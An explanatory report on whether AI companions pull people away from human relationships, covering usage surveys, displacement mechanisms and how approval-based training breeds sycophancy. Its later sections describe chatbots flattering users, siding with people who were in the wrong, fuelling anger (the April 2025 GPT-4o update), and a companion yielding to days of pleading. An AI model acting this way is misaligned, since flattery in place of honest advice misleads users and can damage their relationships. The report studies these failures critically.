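# Would Reliably Kind AI Companions Pull People Away from Human Relationships?

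## What does it mean for AI companions to pull people away from each other?

An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce fluent replies. Developers then tune the model, partly on signs that users liked its answers or kept using it (approval optimisation). The chatbot answers at any hour and at any length, almost always warmly. Many people now use such programs for company, and a common worry is that this comes at the expense of friends, family and civic life. Some writers also ask whether the loss of human ties would contribute to gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over their roles, without any sudden takeover. Both concerns depend on what counts as a companion and as pulling people away.

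### Companions and assistants

An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that people use mainly for tasks and information. Replika and Character.AI are platforms built for relationships and role-play. The technical difference is smaller than the marketing suggests. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) compared the code of four open-source companion systems with that of four assistants. Both groups had a memory that lasts between conversations, a timer that wakes the program while the user is away, and a function for sending messages unprompted. Companion developers more often used the memory to store the model's guesses about the user and the relationship, and they treated the relationship itself as a reason to send a message. Assistant developers used the same parts to keep a task going. Feng and colleagues read the code without running it, so they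 compared the systems' designs, not their effects on users.

Users also turn general-purpose models into companions on their own. The same researchers interviewed ten women who had done this. Nine described the result as a romantic partner, and six had never programmed before. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) examined a Reddit forum with more than 27,000 members for such relationships, and *Large Language Lovers* (2026) reports that general-purpose chatbots are gaining popularity over role-play platforms for companionship. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a May survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center of Americans who use AI for personal or social purposes, found that 83% had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and 8% had used Character.AI.

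Even one person's use of a chatbot is hard to classify. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) sorted people's own descriptions of their chatbots into productive, relational, entertaining or curious, and allowed more than one label for each. Its instructions label "helper, adviser, mentor" as both productive and relational. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines a companion as any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended and even if the user also has practical reasons for using it. This definition is more useful for a question about human relationships, because a person who spends the evening confiding in ChatGPT is no more available to friends than one who spends it on Replika. But it also means that app downloads can't be used to count companions. Someone has to decide which uses qualify, and published figures vary widely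 depending on that decision.

### How many people use them

The best figures for adults come from the United States. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. About half (49%) used chatbots, roughly a quarter used them daily, and one in ten used them for emotional support or advice. The survey asked about companionship separately, and only 4% reported using chatbots for it, according to Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*. Age makes a large difference even among adults. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* reports that 20% of adults under 30 used chatbots for emotional support, compared with 2% of those 65 and over. For companionship, the figures were 7% and 1%.

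Other pollsters report much larger numbers. The Imagining the Digital Future Center, at Elon University, classes 27% of American adult internet users as "AI companion users", meaning that they had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. One purpose was entertainment, which 66% of the group reported. Only 20% of the group had used AI for companionship when lonely. This is about 5% of online adults, close to Pew's 4%. Nine percent of the group, or between 2% and 3% of online adults, had used it for romantic chat. Wording matters even within this survey, since 38% of the group agreed that they sometimes chat with AI "just to feel less alone", nearly double the share who selected the item on loneliness.

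Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), a poll of 1,000 adults, found that 35% had tried a companion app and 8% called themselves frequent users. Few people in Pew's survey used Character.AI, so some of Verasight's respondents were probably thinking of ordinary chatbots. Verasight's *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot* reports that 6% of people surveyed in November 2025 said they had ever felt an emotional or romantic connection with one. A reasonable estimate is that about one American adult in twenty uses a chatbot specifically for company, and about one in ten for emotional support.

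The pool of potential companion users is growing. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65% of US adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Pew found that only 49% use chatbots at all. Growth in the three months between the two surveys can hardly explain this gap, and much of it probably comes from differences in sampling and wording.

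Relationships and personal reflection are a small part of ChatGPT use when measured by messages rather than by people. The standard reference is a 2025 analysis of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises its results: practical guidance made up 28.8% of use, information-seeking 24.4%, writing 23.9%, and relationships and personal reflection 1.9%. Games and role-play added 0.4%, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*.

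Newer figures are higher but measure different things. In a sample of people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, Zhao and colleagues classified 3.2% of conversations as concerning relationships or personal reflection. Anthropic, which makes Claude, found about 38,000 requests for personal guidance among some 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, or 6%. That category includes careers, money, law and health as well as relationships. Neither figure shows that the share of social conversations has risen since Chatterji and colleagues measured it.

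Even at 1.9%, these messages number more than 47 million of the 2.5 billion sent each day, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than a billion users. The share of messages also doesn't show how many people send them. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) tracked participants' use over time and found that the proportion who at some point treated ChatGPT as a companion rose from around 40% after May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025, mostly by voice. The 1.9% figure could reflect a majority of users having an occasional personal exchange or a small group talking to the chatbot for hours, and these patterns would have very different consequences for human ties.

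The timing and length of social use also matter. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that personal use of Claude rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when many people also have time for each other. Emotional support is among the topics that gain. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that conversations about relationships and personal reflection tend to run longer than transactional ones such as translation. Evidence from poorer countries is thinner. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) puts personal use, as opposed to work and coursework, at between 55% and 64% of conversations in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Most of this use, such as health questions, is not companionship.

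### Four outcomes that can move separately

Whether companions pull people away from each other depends on what would have happened otherwise. Knox and colleagues define harm by comparing a user's situation with two alternatives, a world without the companion and a world in which its makers designed it more responsibly. The two comparisons can give different answers. An isolated person could be better off with a chatbot than without one, but worse off than with a version that encouraged them to call a friend.

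The comparison also needs an outcome, and at least four are in play.

*Time with people* is the simplest. Researchers measure it in minutes, or in the number of people someone meets in a day.

*Closeness and loneliness* concern the quality of relationships. Loneliness is the feeling that one's relationships fall short of what one wants, so a person can be lonely in a full house or content alone. Time spent together can easily be a poor measure of closeness. Just over half of the companion users in the Elon survey said they ask AI for advice on difficult situations with other people. If the advice is good, someone who spends an hour with a chatbot instead of a sister might get on better with her. If the advice is sycophantic, meaning that the chatbot agrees or flatters when honesty would serve the user better, that hour might make a quarrel with her worse.

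*Weak ties* are acquaintances such as neighbours, colleagues and fellow members of a group. People rarely turn to them for intimacy, but do ask them questions such as how to fix a boiler, which form to fill in, or whether the new manager is any good. An AI assistant can answer many of these questions. Using AI for ordinary tasks may therefore put weak ties at more risk than using it for companionship, and a survey that asks only about close friends would miss the loss. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research in which even seemingly trivial everyday encounters contributed to happiness and a sense of belonging.

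*Civic participation* means voting, volunteering, attending meetings and belonging to associations or parties. It depends partly on social capital, which is the networks, group memberships and trust that let people cooperate. Someone can have a happy marriage and good friends but never attend a meeting. A technology might therefore reduce civic participation without harming close relationships, or the reverse.

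A finding about one of these outcomes does not carry over to the others. Much of the disagreement about older media comes from treating these outcomes as the same thing.

### The displacement hypothesis and its rivals

The displacement hypothesis is the claim that time spent on a new medium replaces time with other people and lowers well-being. Time with a chatbot has to replace something, but only some of it may replace time with people. The diversion ratio is the share of time spent with AI that would otherwise have been spent with people. If someone uses a chatbot for 30 minutes a day and would have spent 6 of those minutes with people, the ratio is 0.2. The claim about well-being needs separate evidence, because some of the lost company may have been tedious or unkind.

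One rival view is that AI complements human contact. A chatbot might help someone finish a report sooner, leaving the evening free for friends. Zhao and colleagues consider this possibility alongside displacement. A chatbot might also help a shy person practice a conversation and then have it. If this view is right, people who use AI more would spend more time with each other, and the diversion ratio would be negative.

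The other rival hypothesis is that AI only replaces other media. The half hour would come out of television, scrolling or web searches, time with people would stay the same, and the ratio would be near zero. Some of the time may not replace anything, since respondents in the Elon survey also reported using AI while driving or preparing a meal.

These accounts can each be true of different people, so an average near zero could hide large effects in opposite directions. The ratio can also miss lost contact between people. Suppose someone upset at eleven at night talks to a chatbot for ten minutes, feels better, and does not make the hour-long phone call to a friend that would otherwise have followed. Counting the chatbot's ten minutes misses most of the loss. This is functional substitution, in which a new activity replaces contact with people because it meets the need that used to prompt that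 contact, regardless of how long the activity takes. This version of the worry fits companions best, and time-use data alone will tend to understate it.

### Telling cause from coincidence

Surveys give conflicting answers. Rainie and Anderson found that 69% of US adults expect AI to weaken human bonds a lot or somewhat. Yet few of the adults whom Gottfried and colleagues surveyed thought that chatbots had affected their own relationships, and the most common answer was that they neither help nor hurt. Users may be right about themselves and too pessimistic about everyone else. But it is hard to know what would have happened without chatbots, so users may also not notice that they are making fewer calls than they otherwise would.

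Comparing users with non-users can make AI companions look like the cause of loneliness, when people who were already lonely may have been more likely to choose them. This problem is called selection. One respondent in the Elon survey described living a very isolated life because of poor health and relying on AI for social needs. A simple comparison would count that person as a heavy user with few human contacts, although the illness came before both. Researchers try to adjust for such differences. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a survey of Character.AI users, recorded gender, age, relationship status and length of use. But researchers can adjust only for what a survey measures, and illness or a recent bereavement can easily go unrecorded.

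A natural experiment avoids selection by using an accident of geography or timing in place of random assignment. If a mountain blocks the television signal to one village but not to its neighbour, the villagers did not choose their reception, so later differences between the villages are more likely to come from television. The method works only if the accident was unrelated to social life.

A deactivation experiment is a randomised trial in which researchers pay randomly chosen users to stop using a technology and compare them with people who continue. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Because the assignment was random, lonelier people were no more likely to be in one group than the other.

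Trials like this usually report results in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores typically spread around the average, so that readers can compare effects across different scales. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, two weeks without AI lowered loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the one-day group. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, that would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile, a shift too small for most individuals to notice. In-person interaction rose by 0.18 standard deviations, while emotional state and broader psychological well-being showed no significant change, so some outcomes changed without the others. Participants were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and 84% of them used ChatGPT most often for productivity, so their results bear more directly on assistants than on companions.

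## How could a kind machine replace human company, or support it?

In Zhao and colleagues' trial, people who gave up AI for two weeks spent more time with others in person, but the result doesn't show why. AI may have used up their time. It may also have eased the loneliness that would otherwise have led them to see a friend, or made friends seem like hard work by comparison. Other mechanisms would bring people together, so the overall effect depends on which are strongest and for whom. Each mechanism would have effects that researchers could observe.

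### Lost time

If nothing but time matters, the diversion ratio gives the loss of human company directly:

change in human time = −(diversion ratio × AI minutes)

Suppose someone uses AI for 20 minutes a day and would otherwise socialise for 35 minutes, about the average in American time diaries. If every 10 minutes of AI use replaces 1 minute of company, this person loses 2 minutes of company a day, or 6%, which adds up to about 12 hours a year. If every 10 minutes replaces 5, the loss is 10 minutes a day, or 29%, which adds up to about 61 hours a year.

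Economists use diversion ratios to work out which products compete with each other. Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods*, applied the idea to time, using a model by the economist Gary Becker that counts both the money and the time an activity requires. The model predicts that when people cut back on one time-consuming activity, the time tends to go to activities that already fill much of the day and to others that require more time than money, whether or not they resemble the original activity. To test this, the researchers paid randomly chosen users to spend less time on Facebook or Instagram and tracked their phone use with a monitoring app. Offline activities absorbed 39% of the time cut from Facebook and 29% of the time cut from Instagram. Only 6% of the Facebook time went to Instagram and Snapchat, the apps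 most like it.

The researchers worked on behalf of Meta, which owns both platforms, in an antitrust case where the company argued that it competes for time with all kinds of activities. Their finding helps Meta's case. But *Measuring Substitution Patterns in the Attention Economy* (Aridor, 2025) also found that people moved substantial time to non-digital activities when Instagram or YouTube was blocked on their phones.

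Offline time includes work, chores and sleep, so the share spent with other people must be smaller than these figures. In *Where does the time go*, Hall, Johnson and Ross randomly assigned 135 people either to use social media as usual or to give it up for one to four weeks, and asked them to record how they spent each day. *Study reveals how we spend our time during a social media fast* (University of Kansas, 2018) reports that social media had taken time from activities such as working and browsing the web rather than from meaningful conversations with friends. The economist Scott Wallsten analysed time diaries and found that each minute of online leisure was associated with 0.29 fewer minutes of all other leisure, according to a Bureau of Labor Statistics summary. Offline socialising accounted for only part of that difference, and the data showed only correlations. *Social media use, social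 displacement, and well-being*, a 2022 review by Hall and Liu, concludes that social media most likely displaces other media.

We can also guess the ratio from how people already spend their leisure time. *Social Surrogates, Social Motivations, and Everyday Activities* (Gabriel, Valenti and Young, 2016) cites figures showing that American adults spend 13% of their leisure time socialising. If AI drew on each leisure activity in proportion, the ratio would be 0.13, and 20 minutes of AI would displace less than 3 minutes of company. A ratio of 0.5 would mean that AI competes with people far more than with television. The loss of time with people is therefore probably small at current levels of use, though it would grow if people spent hours a day with chatbots.

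The direct test is an experiment in which some people stop using an AI, or start using one, and everyone keeps a time diary. If AI use reduces human contact mainly by taking up time, contact should fall by about the same amount whether people spend their 20 minutes with the AI working on spreadsheets or confiding in it. If those minutes come out of television and other apps, this effect is weak.

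### Eased loneliness

Functional substitution depends on how people feel rather than how much time they have. Psychologists often compare the need to belong to hunger. Gabriel and colleagues describe how, after a rejection, people pay more attention to social cues, shift their opinions towards those of others and become more interested in meeting people. Loneliness is unpleasant, but it gives people a reason to seek each other out. Something that relieves the feeling without providing company could remove that reason. Psychologists call this kind of relief social snacking, because a snack eases hunger and can spoil the appetite for a meal.

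Research on older media provides good support for the first part of this mechanism. The social surrogacy hypothesis is that favourite stories and characters can give people a sense of belonging and protect them from the effects of rejection. Gabriel and colleagues report an experiment in which writing about a conflict with someone close to them lowered participants' mood and self-esteem and made them feel rejected. These effects disappeared among those who then wrote about their favourite television show, but not among those who wrote about watching whatever was on.

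This may not reduce the time people spend with each other. Gabriel and colleagues conclude that surrogates supplement real relationships. They point out that people attached to media figures tend to be extraverted and empathetic, and that chronic loneliness doesn't predict these attachments. This is reasonable evidence against the stereotype that fans are friendless, but it compares different people with each other. A sociable person with many favourite characters could still be less likely to call a friend on a night when television has cheered them up.

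The closest test of this missing step is *Social snacking with a virtual agent* (Krämer, Lucas and colleagues, 2018), in which 79 people interacted with a computer-animated character that either did or did not respond to them with socially appropriate body language. Those who met the responsive character were less willing to take part in social activities afterwards, as functional substitution predicts, but only if they had a high need to belong. The sample was also small, and the researchers measured willingness to socialise rather than actual socialising.

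*Technology as a Social Companion* (Christoforakos and Diefenbach, 2022) reports two studies, of 159 and 236 people, in which those who were more willing to socialise also tended to see technology as more humanlike. This is only weak evidence against social snacking. People who want company may be quicker to see a person in a machine, and the correlation doesn't show whether the machine then satisfies them.

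Functional substitution can cause a larger loss than the time formula allows. A diversion ratio can't be higher than 1 if it is a share of AI time, so 20 minutes of AI could never cost more than 20 minutes of company. But if a five-minute chat on Sunday leaves someone content to skip the usual 70-minute visit to a friend, the loss spread over the week is 10 minutes a day, as much as a ratio of 0.5 in the earlier example. A fuller formula needs a second term:

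change in human time = −(diversion ratio × AI minutes) − time in contacts no longer sought

The first term covers only the minutes that AI takes directly, and the second covers the rest of any meeting that no longer happens. An experiment that measures time with people will detect both. If people lose more minutes of company than they spend with AI, the minutes AI takes directly can't explain the whole loss.

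A sharper test would take people who feel lonely, give some of them an AI companion and others an equally long but impersonal task, and record whom they contacted over the next few days. Both groups would give up the same amount of time, so fewer contacts in the companion group would support functional substitution rather than lost time as the explanation. If loneliness fell but contacts didn't, the companion would have left the desire for human company intact.

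### Higher expectations and less practice

An AI companion could also change what people want from each other. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot. One man treated the chatbot Grok as a perfect model and said the comparison made other people's flaws easier to notice. Another wished for a partner who was a little more obedient, but admitted this was unrealistic. A woman with a boyfriend said she now turned to her AI companion first for emotional support and was less interested in talking to him.

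Higher expectations aren't always harmful. One participant, whose former boyfriend never listened to her, realised through talking to the chatbot that she wanted someone who did. If she holds out for a better partner, she may spend more time alone now but have a better relationship later. Higher expectations are more worrying when no person can meet them, such as an expectation of endless patience at three in the morning. A chatbot could create such expectations without flattering anyone. Knox and colleagues distinguish sycophancy from unconditional amiability, in which a companion always likes the user and never gets angry, even while correcting mistakes or refusing requests. They suggest that this trait alone could reduce people's tolerance for friction. Even an honest, well-designed companion might therefore make human company seem more tiring.

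Sixteen volunteers' accounts can't establish that this happens, and people who were already disappointed in others may be more likely to choose a chatbot. To test it, researchers could randomly assign people to spend several months with or without an AI companion, and ask them to rate the same partner or friends before and after. If the mechanism is real, companion users should give lower ratings to people whose behaviour hasn't changed, and then have less contact with them. The mechanism is wrong if the ratings hold steady, and harmless if users look for better relationships and find them.

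Another concern is that people may get less practice at noticing when they have hurt someone, apologising and sometimes giving way, as friends and couples have to. Some companions let users edit the chatbot's memory or reset it to an earlier state, and Knox and colleagues suggest that people may do this to escape a conflict instead of learning to repair it. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study felt that constant validation from her chatbot had left her less able to comfort other people. But she also said it had taught her to pause before reacting and made her more patient when others lashed out at her.

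Thirteen of the 16 participants had fallen out with their AI companions, and seven had broken up with them. But many of the quarrels were about lost memories, software updates and safety restrictions, so users probably learn little from them about making up with a person who has also been hurt.

People would lose social skills slowly, so a trial lasting a few weeks could easily miss the change. A better test would have observers watch pairs of friends discuss a real disagreement, then watch them do so again a year later. If practice matters, the skills of teenagers and people who have never had a close relationship should decline the most, because they have the least experience.

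### Fewer requests for help

People often get to know each other through the small questions that AI assistants can now answer. A question about a form can turn into a conversation, and the person who answers it may feel free to ask for something later. People may also ask each other for less emotional support, since a chatbot can't be overburdened. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants valued being able to admit to a companion that she was struggling without burdening anyone else.

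Sometimes the people who would otherwise give comfort suggest the chatbot instead. A young autistic man told researchers that when he had a meltdown, his family would tell him to use Kindroid, a companion app. He would go to his room, talk to his AI boyfriends for about 20 minutes and come back calm. His family comforted him less than they might have, but he also rejoined them sooner and in a better state to be with them. It isn't obvious whether the chatbot made this family any less close.

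AI companions that offer practical help may displace human relationships as much as romantic companions do. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 248,830 Reddit posts about AI companions and sorted the companions by role. Romantic companions were often associated with strong attachment. Coaches and guardians were more often associated with disruption to daily life, including damage to offline relationships. The researchers inferred attachment and disruption from what people chose to post, so the pattern is only suggestive. People whose lives are already going badly may also be more likely to want a coach.

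An office or a student residence would be a good place to test this mechanism. Researchers could give an assistant to some people and not others, then count the questions each group asks colleagues or neighbours. The people with an assistant should ask fewer. If the mechanism is right, they should later have fewer conversations about other things too, because the questions had been keeping the acquaintance going. If they ask less but chat as much as before, the assistant has replaced the questions without weakening the relationship.

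### When other people withdraw too

If a chatbot user spends ten fewer minutes with a friend, the friend also loses ten minutes of company, even if the friend has never used AI. A study that compares users with non-users would count that friend as unaffected, so it would understate the loss.

The friend may then turn to a chatbot or the television and become less available to others. Suppose each lost minute of company leads to another 0.2 lost minutes elsewhere. An initial loss of 10 minutes then becomes 10 + 2 + 0.4 + ..., or 12.5 minutes in total. The 0.2 is illustrative. The real figure could be close to zero if people whose friends cancel usually find someone else to see, or much higher in a small group, where a weekly card game for four can end when one player stops coming.

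Trials that randomise individuals are badly suited to finding this effect, because a participant who gives up AI still has friends who use it. Goodman and colleagues mention related research on TikTok, in which a ban on everyone raised the value people placed on other apps more than deactivating a single person's account did. For AI, researchers would need to randomise whole residences, workplaces or groups of friends. If the effect is real, non-users should have less company in groups with high AI use. Knox and colleagues warn that effects on social networks might appear only over long periods and at large scales, so their absence from early studies would be weak evidence against them.

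### How a chatbot could bring people together

The same features could also lead people back to each other. A chatbot's patience makes it useful for rehearsal. Someone who dreads telling a flatmate to move out can practise the conversation several times without upsetting the flatmate, and then have it for real. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study learned from a chatbot to tell a boyfriend at once when he had upset her, instead of waiting until she exploded. This benefit depends on having the real conversation. If rehearsal works, people who practise should raise difficult subjects sooner, and the other person should notice the improvement. If venting to the chatbot is enough for them, rehearsal becomes another form of functional substitution. Practice would also prepare people poorly if the chatbot played the flatmate too gently.

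A companion can also give people the confidence to socialize. Another participant called her AI relationship a trial run. Her companion kept telling her that she was funnier than she thought and should talk to people, and she credited this with helping her make friends when she started college. She later ended the AI relationship because it lacked depth. Her account fits this explanation well, but she may have made friends anyway, since starting college surrounds people with potential friends. A trial would need to show that users approach more people than similar students without a companion, and that some of these meetings turn into friendships.

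The formula can also include time saved on tasks. If AI saves someone 30 minutes of work a day and they spend a tenth of that with other people, they gain 3 minutes of human company. That is more than the 2 minutes lost at a diversion ratio of 0.1 but less than the 10 minutes lost at 0.5. The benefit depends on whether workers keep the saved time, since an employer may fill it with more work. It also applies mainly to assistants, because talking with a companion doesn't save time. Researchers could check whether people who finish their work faster see more of their friends.

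The case for companions is strongest for people who have no one available. Someone who would otherwise have spent the evening alone isn't giving up human company, so any comfort is a gain. Two of Chen and Hiniker's participants used a companion to get through a difficult period, one after a breakup and one during exams, and lost interest once it was over. But five of the seven who broke up with their companions went back, some because they were lonely again. Comfort can help someone through a bad month, but it can also make it easier to put up with isolation they might otherwise have tried to end.

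People should feel less lonely while using an AI companion whether it supports human company or replaces it, so a drop in loneliness doesn't show which is happening. If it supports human company, users should later rebuild their social lives at least as quickly as similar people without a companion, and use it less as they do. If it replaces human company, they should do so more slowly and keep using the companion.

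### What differs from television and social media

Television is an obvious comparison because people already used it for company. It could probably displace more human company than an AI companion could, just by taking up time. Americans watched about three hours a day in 2006, according to figures that Gabriel and colleagues cite, which is nine times the 20 minutes in the worked example. But people can watch television together. Knox and colleagues note that current AI systems often struggle with several people at once, which encourages people to use them alone.

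*When Do Real-World Rejections Motivate People to Seek Out Symbolic Social Bonds* (Murray et al., 2025) describes one-sided bonds with celebrities and fictional characters as having considerable power to satisfy the need for connection, even though these figures don't interact with their admirers at all. A companion that replies, and remembers what the user said yesterday, can probably satisfy that need more fully. Krämer and colleagues' result is consistent with this, since only the responsive agent made anyone less willing to socialise. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) was designed around a related hypothesis, that the more humanlike a chatbot seems to its user, the more it affects the user's dealings with people. The effect could be good or bad, so a more humanlike companion might be better both at replacing a friend and at building confidence.

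Social media users do get replies, but usually from other people. An hour spent messaging a sister is still human contact, even if it replaces a visit, and it may lead to one, whereas an hour with a chatbot involves no human contact. This is one reason not to use findings about Facebook to predict the effects of AI. In an interview for Sony AI's *Studying the Risks and Benefits of AI Companions*, Bradley Knox said that the usual framing of social media harms "misses the relational dimension of companionship". People on social media also get bored, disagree and expect comfort in return, while most AI companions require much less of their users. Attention with few demands seems the difference most likely to increase displacement, because attention from people usually has to be returned.

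AI differs from television in two other ways that make displacement less likely. An AI assistant can save people time, and a chatbot can suggest that a user call a particular friend. Sony AI reports that some companion systems already encourage contact with friends and family. But users may not welcome this. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants declared her love to a chatbot, it told her to love someone in the real world. She kept asking for three or four days, telling it that its refusals hurt her, until it agreed to be her boyfriend.

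## Does training an AI to win approval make it kind?

The chatbot that told a user to love someone in the real world, then gave in after days of pleading, did what she wanted at the time. Whether that was kind depends partly on how the relationship turned out for her. Developers know much more about what users like in the moment than about how things turn out for them, and they can only train a model on what they can measure.

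### How approval becomes a training signal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. OpenAI takes a model that has learned to predict text and trains it on examples of good answers written by people or by existing models, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with a set of reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

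Developers can learn what users like in several ways. Users can rate a reply thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They can also pick the better of two replies, and developers often train a second model to predict these choices so that it can score replies nobody has read. Developers can also track behaviour, such as how long people chat and whether they come back. Knox and colleagues give the example of XiaoIce, a companion chatbot whose makers explicitly optimised it for engagement. Usage figures can shape a chatbot even if developers don't train on them. Before a release, OpenAI tries the new version on a small number of users and looks at their ratings, preferences and usage patterns. A company that does this many times will tend to keep the versions people use most.

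Nearly all of this information arrives early. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he was right to hang up on his brother. If it says yes, he may well give it a thumbs-up that evening, and he won't go back and change the rating if the brothers then don't speak for a year. Ratings mostly record what people want in the moment, which can conflict with what they want in the longer term. Knox and colleagues illustrate this conflict with a smoker who wants to quit. Handing him a cigarette satisfies his desire to smoke now but not his desire to stop.

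How far this pushes a model towards flattery depends on how much weight approval gets. In a simplified version with two signals:

reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

Suppose a model's reward is a weighted average of quality and approval, with weight w on approval. An honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. Training favours the honest answer when w is below about 0.43 and the flattering one when w is above that. These numbers are invented, but they show how a small change in w can change a model's behaviour a lot without anyone intending it.

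### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI. On 24 April 2025 the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about a day.

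OpenAI says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In some cases the chatbot's memory of the user made the problem worse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company called its fuller diagnosis an early assessment, so it isn't clear how much the ratings contributed.

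OpenAI used user approval both as a training signal for the update and as a reason to release it. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, but none of the company's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and the users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update.

OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. When it released GPT-5 that August, it reported significant advances in minimising sycophancy. An audit by Kirgis and colleagues, described in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026), provides some outside support for this. The audit scored overt praise in long simulated conversations, with a maximum of 3. ChatGPT averaged 1.66 with GPT-4o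 and 0.78 with GPT-5.

In October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT again, with advice from more than 170 mental health experts, to respond better to distress and guide people towards real-world support. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update cut responses falling short of the company's standards by 65% to 80%. OpenAI set those standards and used its own graders, and the figures cover the model's responses, not effects on users' friendships. The company also added a test for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

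### Ratings are not the only source

Supervised fine-tuning may contribute more to sycophancy than training on user preferences does, though the GPT-4o episode makes user ratings look like the main cause. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three small open models after each stage of training. On a benchmark of social sycophancy, which covers replies that protect a user's self-image, the models scored between 41% and 53% when they had only learned to predict text, and between 74% and 84% after supervised fine-tuning. Training on preferences then changed little. Across three benchmarks, it raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

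This is good evidence that removing the thumbs-up button wouldn't make models frank, but it doesn't rule out that optimising for approval makes them less so. ChatGPT can learn from the ratings of hundreds of millions of users, which none of the three models did. And if developers write fine-tuning examples with the help of existing models, a new model may pick up habits that those models learned from preference training.

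People's preferences for agreeable replies also vary. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices between AI replies. People chose the more agreeable reply somewhat more often, but often the user was right and agreement was appropriate. The troubling cases were moral or interpersonal claims where the user was wrong. In those cases, the more agreeable reply had a 23-point advantage in Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes on replies, but a 2-point disadvantage in a collection designed to capture diverse values, from annotators in five countries. Who rates the replies, and what they think they are judging, can apparently reverse the preference.

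The same researchers found a larger effect after training than during it. When they placed a profile of the user just before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. Companion developers use memory to store this kind of information, so companions may be especially prone to agree.

### How sycophantic are current models?

Klem and Peters tested four models from 2026 on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. For 1,000 posts in which the forum had judged the writer at fault, they recorded whether each reply validated the writer, softened its criticism or accepted the writer's framing. For another 1,000 conflicts, they presented the story from each side and counted a model as sycophantic if it cleared both people. They ran every test both in the consumer app and through the API, the direct connection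 that programmers and most researchers use.

| Model | Sycophantic responses in the app | Through the API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |

These rates combine all four measures, which include some ordinary tact. A good friend might also comfort someone before telling them they were wrong. Telling both sides of the same quarrel that they were not at fault is harder to excuse, and DeepSeek did this in 43% of cases in its app and 82% through the API. For three of the four models, researchers testing through the API would have found less sycophancy than people got in the app.

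In real conversations the rate is lower, because most users haven't done anything wrong. According to a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 25% of conversations in which people asked Claude for guidance about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, both above the general rate. Relationships are therefore one of the topics on which Claude is most sycophantic, which is unfortunate for human ties.

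Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 standard messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including leading models from September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, and this imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024.

### What approval does to a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on relationships. It first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

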